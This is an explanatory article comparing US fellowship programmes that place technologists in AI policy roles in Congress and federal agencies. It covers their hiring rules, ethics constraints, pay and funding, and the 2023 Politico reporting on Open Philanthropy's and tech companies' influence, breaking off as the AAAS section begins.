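# AAAS Science and Technology Policy Fellowships compared with TechCongress, Horizon and other routes into US AI policy

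## Why do people paid by outside bodies work in the US government?

A policy fellow works in a government office for a limited time, often a year or two, through a programme that places people there. Several such programmes now send scientists and engineers into the parts of the US government that make policy on artificial intelligence (AI). In many cases, a scientific society, a nonprofit or a foundation pays the fellows instead of the government.

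The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, has run its Science and Technology Policy Fellowships since 1973. TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service are younger nonprofits that focus on technology. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, also runs fellowships, and the government has its own program, the Presidential Innovation Fellows, whose members join agencies as federal employees. In all of these programs, the host office is the office where a fellow works, and the sponsor is whoever provides the money.

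The practice extends well beyond AI. The U.S. Senate (2026) keeps a list of fellowship and internship programmes for its offices, with more than ninety entries. They include AAAS, Horizon and TechCongress, as well as the American Nuclear Society, the American Psychiatric Association and the US Navy.

The House and Senate define a fellow slightly differently. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) defines a fellow as someone who serves temporarily in a House office as part of an established mid-career education programme while still receiving their usual pay from a sponsoring employer. The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) also includes anyone who holds a fellowship from an outside body such as a foundation. The Senate definition is closer to how TechCongress works, because the programme itself pays fellows a stipend.

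A permanent staffer may do much the same work as a fellow, but holds an open-ended job and is paid with public money. An agency employee works for the executive branch, which carries out the laws, and normally gets the job through civil service hiring. A lobbyist is privately paid, as many fellows are, but takes instructions from whoever pays them and tries to persuade officials from outside, while a fellow works inside a government office and takes instructions from that office.

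### The shortage of expertise in Congress

Travis Moore, the founder of TechCongress, ran into the shortage in 2012 as legislative director for Henry Waxman, a Democratic representative from California. Moore had to work out Waxman's position on the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act, a bill that offered network operators some protection from liability if they shared personal information with the government during investigations. The operators were to anonymise the information as far as possible, and judging how much that safeguard was worth required technical knowledge. In an interview for Nextgov's *New ideas for an old institution* (2018), Moore recalled that he knew nothing about anonymisation and couldn't find anyone else on Capitol Hill who did. He made 1,700 vote recommendations for Waxman and counted this one among the hardest.

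In Brendan Bordelon's Politico article *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023), Moore says he ended up going to "a big tech company" for the answers, which left him "deeply uncomfortable". Many large internet companies opposed the bill, so a congressional office was relying on an industry with a stake in the vote to explain it. Moore founded TechCongress, so his account is also an argument for his own organisation. But the complaint is much older than TechCongress. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees too often took their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money".

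Congress responded to Bartlett's complaint by creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, says the OTA had a budget of $22 million and around 200 staff by 1995. That year Congress stopped funding the office as part of a wider effort to shrink government. Critics said that its reports came too slowly for the pace of legislation, that some were biased, and that other bodies could do the job.

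Congress never repealed the statute, so an appropriation would be enough to reopen the office. The House voted $6 million for it in 2019, but the final act left the money out. The latest attempt is a bipartisan bill, which Will reported in November 2026 in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. FAS, which itself supplies fellows, has endorsed the proposed office in *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

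The closure of OTA, which people who run or defend fellowships often cite, probably explains less than they suggest. OTA wrote long studies, and a legislative director who needs to know this week whether anonymisation works could not have waited for one. A fellow in the office can answer that kind of question when it comes up. Congress has also rebuilt some of the lost capacity at its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, which set up a science and technology unit in 2019 with plans to grow from 49 analysts to 140. Moore told Nextgov that TechCongress was not trying to replicate OTA and that the two serve different needs.

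People with technical expertise are scarce partly because of how Congress divides its staff. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...* (Irwin 2026) describes how committee staff usually hold most of the technical knowledge and prepare briefings for the committee's members. Staff in each member's personal office, who usually cover AI as one topic among several, then interpret the briefings and fit them to the member's priorities. The majority party hires most committee staff. Members in the minority, or outside the relevant committees, therefore have little expertise to call on.

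As of October 2026, Irwin could find no one in a House member's personal office who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican whose committees do not handle the main AI bills, was about to hire the first. Moran called the post a fellowship, a word Washington uses loosely, but he was recruiting for it directly. Under House Ethics Committee rules, a fellow on the House payroll is a House employee, so the special rules for outside pay do not apply.

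Congressional offices also lack money for staff. About two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay in Congress but just under a third do, because offices cannot find the salary, Moore told Bordelon. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden called congressional offices "woefully underfunded and understaffed" and said that more resources would reduce the need for fellowships. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, pointed out that fellows leave within a year or two and take what they have learned with them, which would mean the programmes ease the shortage each year but do not reduce it in the long run.

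### One placement, from selection to departure

TechCongress, as Nextgov described it in 2018, is a fair model of how a placement in Congress works. The programme selects the fellows. It had no set profile for applicants, but most had formal technical training and an interest in public policy. After an orientation, the new fellows interview with the offices of individual members and with committees. Fellows can look for a member who shares their politics, and the 2018 class joined offices of both parties.

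The programme chooses the pool of fellows, but House rules give members the right to select or approve those who will work for them. The office does not have to pay the fellow a salary. TechCongress, for example, paid its 2018 fellows a stipend of $80,000 with some benefits.

Once the fellow starts, the host office directs the work. Horizon told the Washington Examiner (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*) that its fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". Wyden's aide likewise told Bordelon that the senator sets the direction of his office's technology work. Both have an obvious interest in saying so, but the formal rules also make the member responsible for what a fellow may work on.

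The placement ends when the term runs out, unless the office finds the money to keep the person. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy expert, joined Wyden's office as a TechCongress fellow and stayed as a full-time technologist.

### The legal basis in agencies

The Federation of American Scientists' *Flexible Hiring Resources for Federal Managers* (2023) covers two ways for agencies to take on fellows. Schedule A(r) is a hiring authority for fellowships that lets an agency make a temporary appointment without the usual open competition. The guide's example is the AAAS programme. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 in effect allows an outside employer to lend a member of its staff to the government.

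The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* allows state, local and tribal governments, universities and certain "other organizations" to lend staff to federal agencies. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer advisory, research, educational or development services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The agency that wants the person checks whether the nonprofit qualifies, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, provides guidance on how. Under OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the nonprofit submits its articles of incorporation, its bylaws and proof of its tax status. Certification is permanent, and other agencies may accept it. OPM does not need to approve individual assignments.

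The person must also have worked for the lender for at least 90 days in a career position. This suits a university lending a professor, but it is more awkward for a fellowship programme, which recruits people in order to place them and would have to employ them for three months first.

The agency, the lender and the fellow then sign a written agreement that covers duties, pay, supervision and the conflict-of-interest laws. It can take either of two forms:

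- Under an appointment, the fellow becomes a federal employee for the period and receives federal pay.
- Under a detail, the fellow remains an employee of the nonprofit for most purposes. The nonprofit goes on paying the salary, and the agency may reimburse all of it, some of it or none.

OPM advises that whichever side benefits more should pay more of the cost, except when an organisation cannot afford to. This advice is hard to reconcile with a fellowship in which a nonprofit pays the whole cost and describes the government as the beneficiary.

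Federal conflict-of-interest law applies under both forms. Fellows may not take part in a matter in which they, or the organisation that lent them, have a financial interest. They may not act as anyone's agent in dealings with the government. The first rule covers only financial interests, and a nonprofit can hold strong views on how the government should regulate AI without standing to make money from the outcome.

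An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), either side may end it at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible, and it ends automatically if the lender stops employing the fellow. OPM says agencies should not offer permanent posts to people on loan or use the Act to help anyone change careers. How strictly agencies follow this is unclear. The Washington Examiner mentions a Horizon fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, who later received an offer to stay in government. It does not give the legal authority for that placement.

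The 1970 Act does not support the claim, made in the same article and by Politico in 2023, that it allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of fellows in Congress. The Act provides for loans of staff to a "Federal agency", which it defines to include executive agencies, military departments, the courts and a list of bodies in the legislative branch. The list includes the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office, the Botanic Garden and the defunct OTA, but not the House, the Senate, their committees or the offices of their members. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is hard to describe as one, and the regulation in force in June 2026 names no additions. A nonprofit could use the Act to lend an economist to the Congressional Budget Office, but a fellow in a senator's office is there under the Senate's own ethics rules, and the Act's 90-day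 condition, certification and written agreement do not apply.

### The ethics rules in Congress

In 1977 a House commission concluded that private parties should not pay for the House's official business, and called for a "wall" between official and private money. The House then prohibited "unofficial office accounts", meaning private funds that top up a member's official budget. A select committee soon ruled that the ban covered free labour as well as cash. That ruling alone would have prevented outside bodies from paying fellows, but the committee made an exception for educational programmes that mainly benefit the participant and do not give undue advantage to special interests.

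The Senate has a similar ban and exception. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellowship must be primarily for the fellow's education and not a means of performing the core functions of Senate staff. The supervising senator decides whether a fellowship meets these conditions.

Defenders of AI fellowships usually argue that offices lack expertise and that fellows supply it. This argument fits poorly with the rules, under which a placement must be "primarily" for the fellow's education. A placement can both educate the fellow and supply expertise, but an office that could not handle AI bills without its fellow would have some trouble showing that education was the main purpose.

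House offices should not give fellows duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, apart from broadening the fellow's knowledge. The manual's example is a scientist whose pharmaceutical company keeps paying her salary while she works for the Science Committee. The committee may accept her as long as she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. Members and their staff may not raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own office. Fellows may not carry House business cards.

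The Senate has two versions of its restriction. The stricter one bars fellows from working on issues related to the interests of any outside entity that funds their programme. The narrower one applies only to fellows whose pay comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry". Fellows in a programme with a mixed pool of donors could therefore be exempt from the narrower version but still restricted by the stricter one. Neither version defines the "interest" of a philanthropic foundation.

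The chambers differ most on disclosure. If a fellow with outside pay works in the Senate for more than four weeks, the supervisor must publicly report who pays and how much, at the start, every quarter and at the end. The *United States Senate Manual* exempts people who normally work less than eight hours a week. Full-time fellows who serve more than 90 days must agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct. Those who serve more than 60 days at a pay rate of at least $150,160 a year (the 2025 threshold) must also file a personal financial disclosure.

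The House had no equivalent report in 2016, when the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, and five other organisations asked members to create one. They wrote in POGO's *Congress: Amend House Rules on Congressional Fellows* (2016) that an investigation had found significant conflicts of interest among Senate fellows, and that the lack of disclosure made the same check impossible in the House. The section on fellows in the 2022 House manual still has no public reporting requirement, only a requirement that the sponsoring organisation be willing to state its sponsorship in writing.

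Enforcement in the House is weak for a related reason. The manual requires fellows to follow the same standards of conduct as employees, but it also states that the House cannot technically enforce its rules against people it does not employ. The member is therefore responsible for any breach. The past cases in the manual, several of them about Newt Gingrich in the 1990s, concern members who relied on volunteers and informal advisers, and none involves a fellow from an established programme.

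## How do the five programmes differ?

The table gives the latest terms for each programme as of December 2026, except that most of the FAS terms date from 2023. FAS runs several fellowships, and the table lists the Impact Fellowship, the one that places people in government.

| Programme | Founded | Who can apply | Host offices | Length | Pay | Latest class | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
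| AAAS | 1973 | Scientists with a doctorate; experienced engineers with a master's degree | Agencies, Congress, one judicial post | 1 year | $91,000 for physicists sponsored by their institute | 148 (2025–26) | Scientific societies, foundations and AAAS; agencies for their own fellows |
| TechCongress | 2015 | Technologists with at least 2 years' experience | Congress | 11 or 13 months | Stipend rises with experience ($80,000 in 2018) | 15 (2026) | TechCongress |
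| Horizon | 2022 | Recent graduates to senior professionals with knowledge of an emerging technology | Agencies, Congress, think tanks | 6 or 12 months, up to 2 years in all | $78,000 to $190,000+ | 100+ fellows and alumni in total | Horizon, from foundations and individuals |
| FAS Impact Fellowship | 2021 | Scientists and technologists, depending on the post | Federal agencies, some state governments | Usually 1 year | Depends on the post | 50 placed by mid-2023 | A pool of 20+ philanthropic donors; sometimes the agency |
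| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 2012 | Experienced technologists from outside government | Agencies | 1 year | Federal salary | 17 (2026) | US government |

### AAAS

AAAS is the only one of the five programmes that normally requires a doctorate, though engineers with enough experience can apply with a master's degree. These rules exclude many people who build AI systems, such as a software engineer with a bachelor's degree and ten years at an AI company.

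In Congress, AAAS is partly an umbrella for scientific societies that sponsor their own fellows. The American Institute of Physics pays for two fellows a year. According to its *AIP Science Policy Fellowship; Congressional Placement*, applicants need a PhD in physics or a related field and membership of one of the institute's member societies. The institute selects the fellows, who then join the rest of the AAAS class for a two-week orientation before interviewing with congressional offices. The stipend is $91,000, and some fellows may also be able to keep receiving a salary from their current employer. The institute hopes the fellowship will also help physicists communicate with their representatives in Congress.

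Host agencies generally fund placements in the executive branch, so the number of AAAS fellows depends on agency budgets. In 2023–24 the programme had 276 fellows, 237 of them in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. For 2025–26, AAAS counted 148, with 102 in the executive branch and again 38 in Congress. Six of the 148 work outside government. The number inside government fell by almost half in two years.

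AAAS does not give a reason for the fall, but the most likely one is that agencies stopped paying for the 135 missing fellows. The whole loss came in the branch where agencies pay, during a period when the Trump administration was cutting agency staff and budgets. If fewer scientists had applied, or if AAAS had lost the capacity to run a large class, the congressional group would probably have shrunk too. AAAS warns that class size fluctuates in the first months of each year while fellows wait for security clearances, but that could explain only a small part of the difference.

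The AAAS AI cohort is much smaller, with six of the 38 congressional fellows in 2025–26. AAAS launched it in 2023 as the Rapid Response Cohort in AI, with money from technology companies, and now calls it the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI. Candidates can apply directly from the 2026–27 cycle, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). AAAS also invites nominations, including of people who work in industry.

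It is less clear who pays for the cohort now. AAAS gives itself, the Moore Foundation and partner scientific societies as examples of sponsors of the 2025–26 class, but does not list sponsors for the AI fellows separately. The examples include no technology companies, though some may still be contributing.

The six fellows outside government belong to Pathways to Policy, a pilot that AAAS started in 2025 to place scientists in nonprofits, think tanks and companies. Pathways may partly be a response to the loss of agency posts, though AAAS presents it as a new opportunity. AAAS opened applications for a further year in September 2025. AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* (2026) lists staff covering 15 departments and agencies for 2026–27, along with Congress, the judiciary and Pathways. The fellowship therefore still has a wide range of hosts, but the list doesn't give the class size, so it doesn't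 show whether the number of fellows is still falling.

### TechCongress

TechCongress has no doctorate requirement and places its regular fellows only in Congress. Its early-career track is for people with two to six years of experience, and its mid-career track is for those with eight or more. People with seven years apply to both. Years of graduate study count as experience. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, selection starts with an anonymised review of applications, followed by two interviews. Successful applicants spend three weeks learning how Congress works and another three finding an office.

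TechCongress had 14 fellows in its 2025 class. It wanted 20 for 2026 and broadened its definition of a technologist to include people from fields such as climate technology and digital public services, but ended up with 15. Based on the placements in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, eight of them work for Democrats, six for Republicans and one for the House Appropriations Committee. Nine work on AI, usually alongside other subjects. Jeremy Yu, for example, works for Representative Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, on AI and energy, including power transmission and data centres.

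This mixture fits what Moore told Politico in 2023, that TechCongress avoided fellowships on single technologies. Yet in 2024 it announced an AI Safety Fellowship, which its website now lists as the AI Security Fellowship. TechCongress' page *AI Security Fellowship* is almost identical to the original, with "safety" changed to "security" in most places. Applicants still have to affirm that they have no conflict of interest that would prevent them from joining the "AI Safety Fellowship".

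The programme was for fellows in executive agencies, where TechCongress had never worked before. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given agencies many tasks, such as testing models and writing guidance, and many agencies lacked the staff to do them. TechCongress offered technologists a $190,000 stipend for a year at a department such as Commerce or Energy, starting in August or September 2024. It described the fellowship as a stopgap that would show agencies the value of hiring such people themselves. TechCongress modelled the fellowship on its own 2020 Congressional Digital Service Fellowship, after which the House set up a permanent digital service.

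TechCongress also promised at the time that "we will not run this program again", and applications are closed, so the entry on its website is a record of an old programme, like the 2020 fellowship listed beside it. The launch announcement did not name a donor. TechCongress gives no reason for the name change, though "security" is the word the Trump administration prefers. Anyone who started in September 2024 would have been about four months into the job when President Trump revoked the order the fellowship was meant to help carry out.

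Moore's 2023 statement still holds for Congress, where TechCongress continues to recruit generalists. But TechCongress was willing to make an exception when agencies suddenly needed AI experts.

### Horizon

Horizon specialises in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies, and it accepts a wider range of people than AAAS or TechCongress. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) carries the call for the 2027 class, which has three levels:

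- Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work behind them and no PhD. They receive $78,000 a year and serve for six months.
- Fellows have at least three years of relevant experience or a PhD. They receive $130,000 and serve for twelve months.
- Senior fellows, a level new this year, typically have at least twelve years of experience. They receive $190,000 or more and also serve for twelve months.

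Everyone also gets $17,000 in place of benefits. Pay has gone up quickly. The call for the previous class, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, offered $113,000 to fellows and $75,000 to juniors.

Horizon trains its fellows before they have a placement. From January to March they study part-time and remotely, learning how the federal government works and how to write policy memos, and they finish with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they apply to host organisations, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon. Nearly all find a place, and most get several offers, perhaps because the host gets a trained full-time worker whose salary Horizon pays.

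Some Horizon fellows never work in government, because one of the programme's three tracks places fellows at think tanks. It is the only track open to junior fellows. Past hosts include the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Foundation for American Innovation. Fellows at think tanks can publicly argue for a particular law and are not subject to the congressional ethics rules. Horizon's total of more than 100 fellows and alumni is therefore not directly comparable with TechCongress's 123, all of whom worked in Congress.

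In summer 2026 Horizon added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which is separate from the AAAS cohort that used to have a similar name. The White House had just issued an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI, which gave new work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), among others. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* presents the fellowship as a response to an urgent shortage of staff who understand AI. The government caused part of that shortage, as CISA had lost about a third of its staff in the previous year.

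The Rapid Response Fellowship is for people who can be useful immediately. Horizon encourages former government employees to apply and prefers candidates who hold or have held a security clearance. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to over $200,000 for fellows and from $250,000 for senior fellows. Senior fellows therefore earn at least two and a half times as much as the physicists the American Institute of Physics sends to Congress.

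Horizon can pay this much because it has large donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, based on tax filings. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of that in one 2023 grant. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. They were also the main backers of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded Horizon's first fellows.

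Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people give to charities in the name of the organisation holding the account, so the original donors may not appear in the filings. Horizon states that it takes no money from governments or companies, according to fundsforNGOs, but this does not exclude individuals who made their fortunes in technology. The filings appear with a delay, so these totals do not yet include the grants that pay for the 2026 programmes.

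### The Federation of American Scientists

"FAS fellow" can mean two different jobs, one of which is the Impact Fellow, who works inside a government agency on the agency's own projects. The first Impact Fellow, John Whitmer, served the director of the Institute of Education Sciences, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I’ve always been around people who make a living by caring*. FAS screens applicants and sends finalists to the agency, which makes the final choice. Most of the posts have little to do with AI, and the work ranges from wildfires to housing. The Department of Agriculture gave FAS an award to run a fellowship on food systems, which Impala's *Federation of American Scientists* records as the largest federal grant in FAS's history. Some later placements have been outside Washington, such as a two-year post directing AI engineering for a state government, described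 in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI/ML Engineering Director Fellow*.

The Impact Fellowship's employment terms are less comfortable than Horizon's. Most Impact Fellows are contractors of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and get no health insurance from an employer, according to the *Impact Fellowship FAQ* (2023). Instead, they get an extra $2,000 a month for health and living costs. FAS places them through mechanisms such as the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which requires 90 days in a career position with the lending organisation. It is hard to see how a newly recruited contractor would meet that condition, and FAS does not explain this.

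A Policy Entrepreneurship Fellow, by contrast, stays outside government and tries to get their own policy idea adopted, writing a memo about it and looking for officials and allies who might support it. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* sets the 2026–27 commitment at about five hours a week for five months, with a $5,000 stipend. Fellows can keep their jobs. No host office directs their work, so they are more like advocates than like the other fellows in this comparison.

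The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) ran an earlier AI safety group with the Aspen Institute from January to June 2025. Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt (2025), in *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future*, introduce six fellows and their memos, which include proposals for a national centre on the reliability of advanced AI and for a way to assess the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. Interest appears to have grown since then. FAS's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports 3,700 applicants for the group announced in October. That is a large number for a part-time post that pays $5,000, although the small time commitment probably attracts applicants.

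### Presidential Innovation Fellows

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal purchasing and buildings, has run this government-paid programme since 2013. By 2024 it had placed more than 250 fellows at over 50 agencies, according to OrangeSlices AI.

Under President Biden, the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme became part of the government's effort to recruit AI specialists. It took on two classes in 2024. Government Executive's *GSA announces 11 new Presidential Innovation Fellows to focus on AI* (2024) covers the second, which was the programme's first class to work only on AI.

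The programme survived the cuts of 2025. The 2026 class has 17 fellows at ten agencies, including the State Department, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models. GSA's examples of the work include building AI tools to speed up infrastructure permits and preparing the Department of Veterans Affairs to use AI. Most of this is about how the government uses technology, whereas TechCongress warns applicants that they will advise on policy and will not deliver products.

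The US Tech Force has not replaced the programme either. The Office of Personnel Management launched the Tech Force in 2025 for a similar purpose, to bring technologists into agencies for limited periods. But GSA was still recruiting Innovation Fellows in 2026, and described them as one of several ways it hires technical staff. The U.S. Digital Corps, a two-year federal fellowship for people early in their careers, has also continued, and Nextgov's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026) reports on its graduates. The 2026 executive order told the personnel office to expand cybersecurity hiring through the Tech Force, so the Tech Force may well become the bigger programme.

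The government has kept hiring technologists on its own payroll while AAAS has lost more than half of its executive branch fellows. AAAS sends mostly scientists with doctorates, whereas the federal schemes look for people who can build software.

### What fellows do afterwards

Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. TechCongress says that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society organisations, and a third return to industry in more policy-focused jobs. These figures don't show which programme keeps more people in public service, because Horizon's covers "policy" as well as government and so presumably includes jobs at think tanks. If TechCongress counted in the same way, it could report at least two-thirds, and nearly everyone if policy jobs in industry qualified.

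A narrower measure is how many fellows stay in Congress. As of 2025, TechCongress had placed 123 fellows there, 30 of whom had become full-time congressional staff. That is 24%, or 28% excluding the 14 fellows still serving. This is roughly in line with the just under a third that Moore gave in 2023. AAAS gives no rate and says only that many of its more than 4,000 alumni remain in policy work.

All these figures come from the programmes, which use them to recruit. They are also weak evidence of what a fellowship adds, because applicants usually want to work in policy already, and some would have found policy jobs without one.

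### Which route suits which candidate

A scientist with a doctorate who wants to work in Congress has the most options. AAAS suits someone who values a large alumni network and has a society in their field that sponsors fellows. Horizon generally pays more and teaches the basics of policy first. TechCongress is the more natural way into Congress for an engineer without a graduate degree, provided they have at least two years of work experience. New graduates with no work experience can apply for a junior place at Horizon, but only at a think tank.

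Someone with a security clearance and several years in cybersecurity or AI would do best with a programme like Horizon's Rapid Response Fellowship, if Horizon runs it again. The Presidential Innovation Fellows and the Tech Force suit people who would rather build systems than write memos. The FAS policy-writing fellowship is the only option here for people who cannot leave their jobs or move to Washington.

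Citizenship rules narrow the choice further. TechCongress accepts only US citizens and people covered by or eligible for DACA, the scheme that protects some immigrants who arrived as children. The American Institute of Physics also accepts permanent residents. Applicants for the regular Horizon Fellowship need only be eligible to work in the United States, according to Rutgers, but the Rapid Response Fellowship requires citizenship.

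## What did Politico report in 2023, and how did the programmes answer?

Brendan Bordelon, a technology reporter at Politico, published two investigations into AI fellows in late 2023. The first, on 13 October, was about Horizon and its main funder, Open Philanthropy. The second, on 3 December, was about AAAS and five technology companies. At the time, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was leading an inquiry into how Congress should regulate AI, and critics were already complaining that senators had listened mostly to the heads of technology companies.

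### Horizon and its first funder

Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) repeated the list of offices in Fortune. Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, the New Mexico Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or something close to it. A fourth fellow, who had come to Congress straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who had recently proposed requiring companies to get a government licence to develop the most advanced AI systems. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

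Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* confirms the funding. It records $2,869,940 for the first class and names all 15 fellows and their hosts. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to agencies and two to Congress (Heinrich's office and a Senate Commerce subcommittee). Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", a strong phrase given that the funder publishes its fellows' names.

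Open Philanthropy at first ran the fellowship under its own name. Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot explained why in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, an interview published in The Chronicle of Philanthropy in 2023, the month after Bordelon's first article. He had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity to run one through, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project. The plan was to set up a separate organisation later, with Open Philanthropy as one of several funders.

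Horizon's other funders contributed little at first. Its tax return for 2022 shows income of $11,937,990, exactly $100,000 more than the grant it received from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Grant databases date that grant to 2023, but Horizon seems to have counted it as 2022 income. If so, Good Ventures supplied more than 99% of Horizon's income in the year Horizon became independent.

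Open Philanthropy also had links to the leading AI companies. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, later sat on OpenAI's board and is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Zwetsloot had worked for OpenAI for a few months as a contractor. In 2022, Helen Toner was both secretary of Horizon's board and a member of OpenAI's board.

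These links are real, but critics are inferring from them that Horizon's fellows served the companies' interests. The OpenAI money is weak support for that inference, since a grant to what was then a nonprofit does not earn the donor a return. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is a more ordinary financial interest.

### The criticisms of Horizon and the replies

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told Bordelon that the network drew Congress's attention away from the harm AI was already doing and towards speculative catastrophes.

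Zwetsloot answered that Horizon takes no policy positions, passes none on to its fellows, and lets the fellows and their hosts set the agenda. He gave The Chronicle of Philanthropy examples of the fellows' work. One had helped to run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks, while others had studied technology infrastructure in Africa or audited AI tools for equity. The audits addressed the kind of present harm that the critics wanted Congress to look at.

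But a funder does not need to instruct fellows if it recruits people who already share its concerns. In its first call for applicants, in 2021, Open Philanthropy wrote that managing the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology was one of its top priorities, and that the fellowship was for people with an interest or expertise in those impacts. The recommended reading in its second call, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, included Open Philanthropy's own priorities and several pieces by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and many effective altruists give priority to catastrophic risks from AI.

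Bordelon also cited a 2022 document about the fellowship that mentioned candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks. According to the same document, applicants were not expected to hold a particular worldview. Together, the documents support a mild version of the criticism. Open Philanthropy openly wanted to help people who shared its interests get into government, but there is no sign that it tested applicants' beliefs.

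Raji also objected to licensing. The New American, a right-wing magazine that retold Bordelon's story, quoted Raji as arguing that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench firms that were already dominant. The firms with ties to Open Philanthropy were among them. The former OpenAI employee in Blumenthal's office made the suspicion of industry influence more concrete. Asked about fellows from big AI companies, Zwetsloot said that they do not necessarily support their old employers and that some are quite critical because of what they saw there.

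Tim Stretton, who directs work on congressional oversight at POGO, saw a clear conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner quotes him complaining that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write the rules for its own field. Horizon replied that its fundraising policy is to turn down donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes.

Stretton's wording doesn't describe Horizon well, because Horizon's main donor was a philanthropic foundation and Horizon says it takes no corporate money. Horizon's reply is also incomplete, because its fundraising policy, as Zwetsloot described it, would not exclude a donor who has no particular bill in mind but hopes Congress will worry more about catastrophic risk.

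David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman from Colorado, raised the question of disclosure. The Senate already requires supervisors to report who pays a fellow, but for a Horizon fellow they would probably name Horizon, not its donors. Horizon left its donors' names out of the public version of its 2022 tax return, as the law allows. The Good Ventures grant is public only because Good Ventures reports its own giving. Later donors are harder to trace. In 2024, when Horizon's income was $13.1 million, three donor-advised funds listed by Grantable gave it $11.2 million.

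Zwetsloot said that he had run Horizon independently from the beginning and that the relationship with Open Philanthropy was "really hands-off". Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, also said Horizon was independent, and denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. He said Horizon's founders "originally started the fellowship as consultants to Open Phil" and ran it that way until they had an organisation that could pay the fellows itself.

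That explains why the early calls carry Open Philanthropy's name, but consultants are not independent of their client in the usual sense. Under the first call's terms, Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly, and a fellow could stay for a second term only if Open Philanthropy agreed, which gave it at least formal power over how long fellows stayed in government offices. Levine's denial is easier to accept for the fellows whom Horizon later selected and paid itself.

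The senators' offices offered a different defence, saying that they supervised the fellows' work. The ethics rules require this supervision, and it is a fair answer to the idea that Open Philanthropy was giving orders. It is a weaker answer to Raji and Venkatasubramanian, who worried about which problems a fellow would think worth bringing to a senator.

### Five companies and the AAAS cohort

In December Bordelon wrote about AAAS, a much older and less controversial organisation. It had placed six fellows in Senate offices as its Rapid Response Cohort in AI, and technology companies were covering part of the cost.

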